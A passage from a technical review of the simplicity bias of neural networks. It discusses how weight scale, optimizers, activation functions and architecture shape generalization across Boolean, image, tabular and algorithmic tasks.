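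Seleznova and Kutyniok tracked the NTK of ReLU networks with 20 layers of 300 neurons during training on MNIST, starting from σ_w² of 1.0, 2.0 and 2.2. They computed it on 100 images, ten from each class, at several points over 3,000 passes through the data. At the start, the kernel values did not depend on whether two images had the same label. During training, the values for same-class pairs rose relative to those for different-class pairs, most rapidly early on. A larger gap appeared to go with better performance. Because this structure depends on the labels, no prior over functions can contain it before training.

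For ReLU, though, "chaotic" means only that gradients grow with depth. Inputs become more alike from layer to layer even at σ_w² = 2.2, and the paper proves that the kernel value for two different inputs stays, on average, at least a quarter of the value for an input with itself. In a deep chaotic tanh network without biases, that fraction falls to zero. The ReLU networks therefore started with the relations between images largely intact, so their success in learning the classes is weak evidence about networks that have lost those relations.

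### Initial weight scale under different optimizers

Das and colleagues tested most directly whether training erases the initial prior, by measuring how much a trained network's accuracy still depends on σ_w. They trained 6,250 nine-layer residual networks (ResNet-9) on 40,000 CIFAR-10 images, covering every combination of 25 values of σ_w from 0.1 to 2.5, five optimizers, five batch sizes and ten random seeds. They trained each network for 300 passes through the training data and kept the version with the lowest loss on a separate validation set. They defined initialization memory as the difference between the highest and lowest average test accuracy across all values of σ_w.

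With plain SGD at a learning rate of 0.001 and a batch size of 128, test accuracy fell from 85.0% at σ_w = 0.1 to 58.6% at σ_w = 2.5, although training accuracy stayed above 99%. With Adam, test accuracy fell only from 86.9% to 84.5% over the same range. AdamW and Muon, two other optimizers that adapt their steps, were about as stable as Adam. Training with SGD for 5,000 passes instead of 300 left SGD's drop in accuracy almost unchanged, so short training does not explain it.

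The point at which training stops also matters. At σ_w = 2.5, the Adam networks first fitted their training data after about 15 passes, with a validation accuracy of 80%, which rose to 86% by the end of training. The SGD networks took about 79 passes to fit the data, and their validation accuracy then rose only from 60% to 61%. The Boolean and image experiments on tanh networks stopped at the first perfect fit, so they would have missed any late recovery like the one under Adam.

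Das and colleagues explain the difference with a network that has only two weights, a and b, and the loss (abx − y)². When the training steps are infinitely small, the weights follow

da/dt = −2(abx − y)·bx and db/dt = −2(abx − y)·ax,

so a² − b² never changes, and the network keeps a trace of its starting point however long it trains. Real training breaks this rule in several ways. The noise and finite size of SGD steps change a² − b² by an amount proportional to η²/b at each step, where η is the learning rate and b here stands for the batch size. A penalty on large weights with strength λ shrinks it by an amount proportional to λη, and adaptive optimizers change it by an amount proportional to η. Adding these up over a training run gives an estimate of how much the network has forgotten:

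| SGD training run | Accumulated forgetting | Gap in test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| batch 128, η = 0.001, 300 passes | 0.0007 (from η²/b) | 26.5 points |
| batch 128, η = 0.001, 5,000 passes | 0.012 (from η²/b) | about 26 points |
| batch 16, η = 0.01, 300 passes | 4.7 (from η²/b) | 9.7 points |
| batch 128, η = 0.01, λ = 0.001 | 0.94 (from λη) | 17.4 points |
| batch 128, η = 0.01, λ = 0.005 | 4.7 (from λη) | 0.9 points |

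The two kinds of forgetting are not interchangeable, since the same total of 4.7 left a gap of 9.7 points in one case and 0.9 points in another. The group uses these sums to organize the results, not as a theorem about real networks. Networks trained with a standard recipe of large steps, momentum, weight decay and altered copies of the training images reached 94.2% at a batch size of 128, whether σ_w was 0.1 or 2.5.

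From this, Das and colleagues conclude that the simplicity preference that matters in practice comes from the regularization that builds up during training, not from the map between parameters and functions. If so, the prior-based account would be wrong about ordinary image classifiers. But their conclusion follows only if σ_w changes the prior, and it probably hardly does in these networks.

Batch normalization rescales a layer's outputs to a fixed mean and variance across each batch of images. In a standard ResNet it follows every convolution, so multiplying a convolution's weights by 25 doesn't change anything the network computes afterwards. Only the last layer is not normalized, and larger weights there mostly enlarge all the class scores together, so the winning class stays the same. The random functions at σ_w = 0.1 and σ_w = 2.5 should therefore be nearly the same, and Adam would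 have no weakened prior to repair.

Larger initial weights do make the training steps smaller relative to the weights. If the output stays the same when the weights grow by a factor c, the gradient shrinks by c, and a step of SGD changes the weights' direction by c² times less. Raising σ_w from 0.1 to 2.5 makes this change 625 times smaller. At large σ_w, SGD may therefore fit the data mostly by adjusting the last layer and leave the convolutions close to random, much as in the ReLU networks of Mehta and colleagues. Weight penalties restore the step size by shrinking the weights, and Adam corrects for small gradients, so this explanation would also predict that training with either one erases the initial prior. It would predict that longer training with SGD doesn't, because the last layer has already fitted the data.

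The results still count against one form of the prior-based account, in which training reproduces the posterior regardless of the optimizer. If that were true, networks with the same prior could not differ by 26 points. The account could still be right, but only about optimizers and settings that let all the layers learn, or as an explanation of why networks beat chance at all, which even the worst of these networks did by a wide margin.

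### The search for a chaotic network that generalizes

A network that started with a nearly flat prior and still reached good test accuracy would undercut the account, but none of these papers reports one. The ResNets trained with Adam reach good accuracy but probably don't start with a flat prior, and the ReLU networks in the counting and Bayesian experiments cannot have one. The most promising candidates are some of Seleznova and Kutyniok's deep chaotic tanh networks, which fitted their data and changed their kernels substantially, but the experiment did not examine how they perform on new images.

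This supports the account only weakly, because nobody designed these experiments to look for a counterexample. The poor generalization of the tanh networks on Boolean functions and images is still the stronger evidence, although they might have generalized better if training had continued past the first perfect fit.

Showing that a network is in the chaotic phase would also not be enough, because a shallow chaotic network can still strongly favour simple functions. In a convincing counterexample, a Bayesian calculation from the same prior would predict accuracy near chance, and the trained network would do much better. For 128 training images, this calculation takes little more than inverting a 128 by 128 matrix, so one could easily add it, and a test set, to the tanh experiment.

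## Tasks on which a weaker simplicity bias does better

Several groups have found tasks on which networks with a weaker simplicity bias beat ordinary ones. This is consistent with the prior-based account, because a network whose prior favours simple functions should do badly on some complex ones.

### The price of doing well on simple targets

The no-free-lunch theorem has a short proof for Boolean functions. For a fixed set of training inputs, a learner sees the same data from every target that gives those inputs the same labels, so it makes the same predictions for all of these targets. On any unseen input, half of these targets have the label 0 and half have the label 1, so the learner is wrong for exactly half of them. This holds for every set of training labels, so the learner's error on unseen inputs, averaged over all targets, is 0.5 whatever its prior.

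A simplicity bias raises the average error on complex functions, but the increase is easy to overlook because there are so few simple functions. Suppose a learner on seven-bit inputs has an error of only 0.05 on every function with a complexity of up to 64 bits. If there are about 2ᴷ functions of complexity up to K, these make up one in 2⁶⁴ of all functions, and the learner's average error on the rest must be above 0.5, but by less than 10⁻¹⁹. Mingard and colleagues point out that a marginal loss on each complex function is enough to offset large gains on the simple ones.

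Some functions pay far more than their share, and kernel regression shows which. Write the bits as −1 and +1, let the target f be a product of k of them, and train on every input except x. A kernel with eigenvalue μ_k for such products then predicts

f(x) · (1 − h/μ_k)

on the missing input, where 1/h is the average of 1/μ over all the products. The prediction has the right sign only if μ_k is larger than h. For three bits, with an eigenvalue that halves at each degree, the factor in brackets takes these values:

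| Target | Number of such products | Eigenvalue | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 8 | 0.70 |
| One bit | 3 | 4 | 0.41 |
| Product of two bits | 3 | 2 | −0.19 |
| Product of all three bits | 1 | 1 | −1.37 |

The factors of the eight products add up to zero, apart from rounding, and would for any positive eigenvalues. If the eigenvalues were equal, every factor would be zero. The kernel in the table gets the simplest targets right and as a result does worse on the others. It does worst on parity, the product of all the bits. Flipping any single bit changes the parity, so the most similar inputs always have opposite labels. More data does not help, because if the target has the smallest eigenvalue, the sum of prediction times label over the unseen inputs is never positive, whichever inputs those are.

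This fits the result of Mingard and colleagues, whose tanh network with σ_w = 1 did worse than random on five-bit parity after training on half of the 32 inputs. The same kind of network did learn seven-bit parity from 100 of the 128 inputs, and the group suggests that the larger training set helped. A larger training set would not have helped a fixed kernel, so either training changed the network's features or the prior of a network 40 neurons wide differs from that of a very wide one. The kernel argument is also only approximate here, because these networks took zeros and ones as inputs.

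In theory, the ranking of the priors reverses for very complex targets. The group computed PAC-Bayes bounds from its extrapolated priors, and at the largest complexities the bound was lower for σ_w = 8 than for σ_w = 1, because the flatter prior gives those functions more probability. Both bounds exceed 0.5 there, so neither guarantees anything, and the gap between the trained networks closed but did not reverse. A flatter prior should produce a visible gain only on a target that is complex but still has some structure that the prior favours.

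### What sets the bias of a random network

Weight variance is one of several ways to change the bias. Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, compared many architectures before any training. They drew random weights, evaluated each network on a grid of points in two dimensions, and treated the outputs as a grey image. Their main measure of complexity is the average frequency in that image,

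C(f) = Σ |f̃(k)| · ‖k‖ / Σ |f̃(k)|,

where f̃(k) is the Fourier coefficient for frequency k. Smooth images score low and noise scores high. A measure based on polynomials and another based on LZ compression gave closely correlated results.

| Lowers complexity | No effect | Raises complexity |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU and similar activations | Width | Other activations, such as tanh and sine |
| Small weights | Size of the biases | Large weights |
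| Layer normalization | | Depth |
| Residual connections | | Multiplying signals together, as in attention |

ReLU networks kept their low complexity at every depth and weight size, while in tanh, Gaussian and sine networks both depth and large weights raised it sharply. This agrees with the kernel calculations, but the result for biases fits them less well, since large biases should push a tanh network back into the ordered phase. The group's default biases lay between −1 and +1, with a variance of one third, and an erf network with σ_w² = 4 needs a bias variance about ten times as large to leave the chaotic phase.

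Layer normalization, which rescales a layer's signals to mean zero and variance one, removed the influence of weight size for every activation function. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, kept complexity near its minimum at any depth. A tanh network with either component would probably keep much of its simplicity bias however large its initial weights were, which limits where the large-weight test can work.

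The supplement to *Neural Redshift* formally states that, of two architectures, the one whose preferred complexity is closer to the target's generalizes better. This is too strong as a general law, because one number cannot describe a target. For example, the σ_w = 1 network does poorly on the repeated pattern 1001, even though the pattern is simple. The group itself describes matching the complexity as helpful but far from sufficient.

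### Activation functions learned for one task

If the activation function controls the bias, an algorithm can search for the bias that suits a task. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) represented an activation function by its heights at about 50 points between −5 and +5, joined by straight lines, so that it could take almost any shape. An inner loop trained a small network with the function fixed, and an outer loop adjusted the heights to lower the loss on held-out examples. Each round started from new random weights and a new split of the data, which kept the function from adapting to one particular network. The group then trained new networks with the finished function.

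On the image classification datasets MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, the learned activation functions performed about as well as ReLU, with slight gains on the last two. When the search started from ReLU, it ended at a smooth curve very similar to GELU, a widely used activation function. When it started from zero, it found wavelet-like functions that performed equally well. ReLU's bias is therefore close to the best the method could find for these images, although other biases work too.

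The result changed when the same networks had to output the class as a single number, which the group then rounded to the nearest class. Class numbers in CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST are arbitrary labels, so the target jumps between unrelated values. The table gives test accuracy in per cent for networks with four hidden layers:

| Activation function | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
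| ReLU | 76.7 | 73.9 | 42.9 | 16.1 |
| Learned on MNIST | 79.7 | 73.0 | 41.0 | 18.2 |
| Learned on Fashion-MNIST | 64.3 | 75.1 | 39.7 | 23.7 |
| Learned on SVHN | 61.0 | 73.2 | 54.1 | 19.2 |
| Learned on CIFAR-10 | 57.6 | 74.5 | 41.0 | 22.6 |

Each learned activation function beat ReLU on the dataset it was learned on, by 1 to 11 points of accuracy. The more accurate networks also computed more complex functions, measured by how much the output rises and falls along a straight line between two training examples. But the function learned on CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy on MNIST by 19 points, and three of the four learned functions did worse than ReLU on average across the four datasets. In a separate test with one hidden layer on Fashion-MNIST, the average search result reached 56.6%, compared with 53.1% for ReLU, so luck in the search does not explain the gains. The best search result reached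 57.2%.

On 16 datasets of tabular records, such as credit or electricity data, ReLU networks generally did worse than boosted decision trees. Teney and colleagues closed the gap by tuning a single number α in the activation tanh(αx). Multiplying the input of tanh by α has the same effect as multiplying the weights and biases that feed it, so they were in effect tuning σ_w on real data. The best level of complexity varied between datasets, and on some of them low complexity and ReLU did well. The networks had one to four hidden layers, too few for large weights to erase the similarity between inputs. Separate learned functions for each column of the table did best, sometimes better than the trees, because they let the output jump at particular values of one column, as a decision tree does.

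The largest gains came on 22 algorithmic tasks, such as adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 27. ReLU networks averaged 19.9% test accuracy, compared with 54.0% for networks with an activation function learned for each task and 61.5% for networks with one activation function learned on all the tasks together. On addition, networks with the learned function also converged about ten times faster and showed essentially no grokking. The ReLU figure may understate what those networks can do, since the runs used no weight decay and stopped after 60,000 steps, and some networks generalize much later than that.

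A simplicity bias can also make a network rely on the wrong feature. The group pasted an MNIST digit and a CIFAR-10 photograph into one image. Either part was enough to predict the label. ReLU networks relied on the digit alone and scored at chance when only the photograph was informative. An activation function learned for the photographs made the network rely more on them, but with enough training the network went back to relying mainly on the digit.

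### Image classifiers under distribution shift and attack

Even within image classification, the best strength of the bias depends on the test. In *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) adjusted the bias of CLIP models, which OpenAI had trained to match pictures with captions, and then trained them further on specific tasks. They replaced ReLU with a smoother activation function in the ResNet versions and scaled the layer normalization in the transformer version. They measured the bias as the model's sensitivity to coarse patterns in an image divided by its sensitivity to fine detail, so a higher ratio means a stronger simplicity bias.

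| Model | Sensitivity ratio | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 and two shifted versions | Accuracy under the PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard ReLU | 1.59 | 90.7% | 41.2% |
| ResNet-50, smoother | 2.39 | 92.1% | 26.6% |
| Transformer, scale 1.2 | 2.77 | 93.7% | 22.6% |
| Transformer, scale 0.9 | 3.31 | 94.0% | 17.3% |

A stronger bias slightly improved accuracy on the original test images and on similar images from new sources, but it made the models much easier to fool with PGD, an attack that uses the network's gradients to find small, harmful pixel changes. On a set of wildlife photographs, the ResNets again did best with a somewhat stronger bias than usual, while the transformer did best with a weaker one. Chang and colleagues attribute this difference to the transformer starting with a stronger bias.

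The attack results are less certain than the other results. A smoother activation function gives the attacker smoother gradients to follow, so the networks may look more vulnerable partly because the attack is stronger. The Pixle attack is a useful check because it uses only the model's output scores. Under Pixle, the ResNet-50's accuracy was 15.6% with ReLU and 3.6% at the smoother setting, which suggests that this network really is more vulnerable when the activation is smoother. The transformer's accuracy under Pixle was 91% to 93% at every setting.

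### Boolean functions with noisy inputs

Noise in the training data can make a simple wrong function fit as well as the right one. Suppose a function is 1 only when five particular bits are all 1, and each input bit is flipped with probability 0.2 before the learner sees it. When the learner sees all five as 1, they were all 1 originally only 0.8⁵ ≈ 33% of the time. The best guess on noisy inputs is therefore always 0, so a learner that minimizes its error on them will never find the function.

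Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Trapped by Simplicity*, studied this problem with transformers, training on noisy inputs and testing on clean ones. They measured complexity by sensitivity, the average number of bits whose flip would change the output. For a random function on many bits n, they proved that the best predictor for noisy inputs has an average sensitivity of about

(n/π) · arccos(2p(1 − p) / (p² + (1 − p)²)),

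where p is the probability of a flip. The random function itself averages n/2. With 20 bits and p = 0.2, noise thus lowers the sensitivity of the best answer from 10 to about 6.9.

Parity and the majority vote of an odd number of bits are exceptions, because the best predictor on noisy inputs is the function itself. Transformers learned both, and on majority votes the median of 300 transformers beat the best of 300 LSTMs. But on 3,200 random functions that depend on only five to eight of the input bits, transformers generally failed on clean inputs while scoring close to the best possible on noisy ones. They did worse the more the function differed in sensitivity from the best predictor on noisy inputs.

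This correlation does not isolate the simplicity bias, because the target function usually has a higher error on noisy inputs than the simpler predictor, so any learner that minimizes error would avoid it. Peters and colleagues therefore built a target whose error on noisy inputs was almost the same as that of a much less sensitive function. The transformers learned the less sensitive function. They learned the true target when the loss included a penalty for low sensitivity, but only for a narrow range of penalty strengths. (The paper's abstract describes the penalty in the opposite direction.) LSTMs, which have a weaker simplicity bias, also failed on this target because they memorized the training data, so weakening the bias was not enough without something to replace it.

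Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, compared transformers with plain fully connected networks on learning the parity of a hidden half of the input bits, in more than 50,000 training runs. Both kinds of network reliably learned parities on 16-bit inputs from 8,000 noiseless examples, out of 65,536 possible inputs. There are only 12,870 ways to choose the hidden half, so a learner that considered only these parities could in principle find the right one from about 14 examples. The networks fall between this learner and one with a uniform prior over all functions. Parity has a short description but the highest possible sensitivity, so whether it counts as simple depends on the measure.

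With ten times as many examples, the fully connected networks learned parities on 22 bits, while the transformers reached only 60% test accuracy despite training for longer. When some of the labels were wrong, the transformers did better, and the fully connected networks tended to memorize the errors. Paren attributes both differences to the transformers' stronger simplicity bias. Other factors could contribute, because the transformers had about 35 times as many parameters and, unlike the fully connected networks, used weight decay and dropout. In some cases, the transformers also failed to fit the training data. With 80,000 examples of an 18-bit parity and a fixed number of steps, their training accuracy was only 50.6%, but they learned the parity perfectly with ten times as many steps.

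### A changed preference and no preference

These results are evidence that generalization depends on the match between the prior and the target, but not that a network with a nearly uniform prior can generalize. A learned activation function replaces one strong bias with another. The functions that succeeded at modular addition resembled sine waves whose frequency varied with the version of the task, which suits a target that repeats. Mehta and colleagues found that sine networks with large initial weights scored at chance on photographs.

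*Neural Redshift* includes a network with no bias toward any frequency. It has a single layer of sine functions, one for each frequency in the image, and training adjusts only their amplitudes and phases. With random weights, all frequencies are equally strong on average and the output looks like white noise. When trained on 40% of the pixels of a 64 by 64 photograph, the network fitted those pixels perfectly, but its predictions for the rest looked random. ReLU networks trained on the same pixels lost detail but produced a recognizable picture.

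The prior-based account predicts this, but it is an easy case for that account. Unlike in a deep tanh network, training cannot change the network's features here because the frequencies are fixed, so it cannot supply the preference that the prior lacks.
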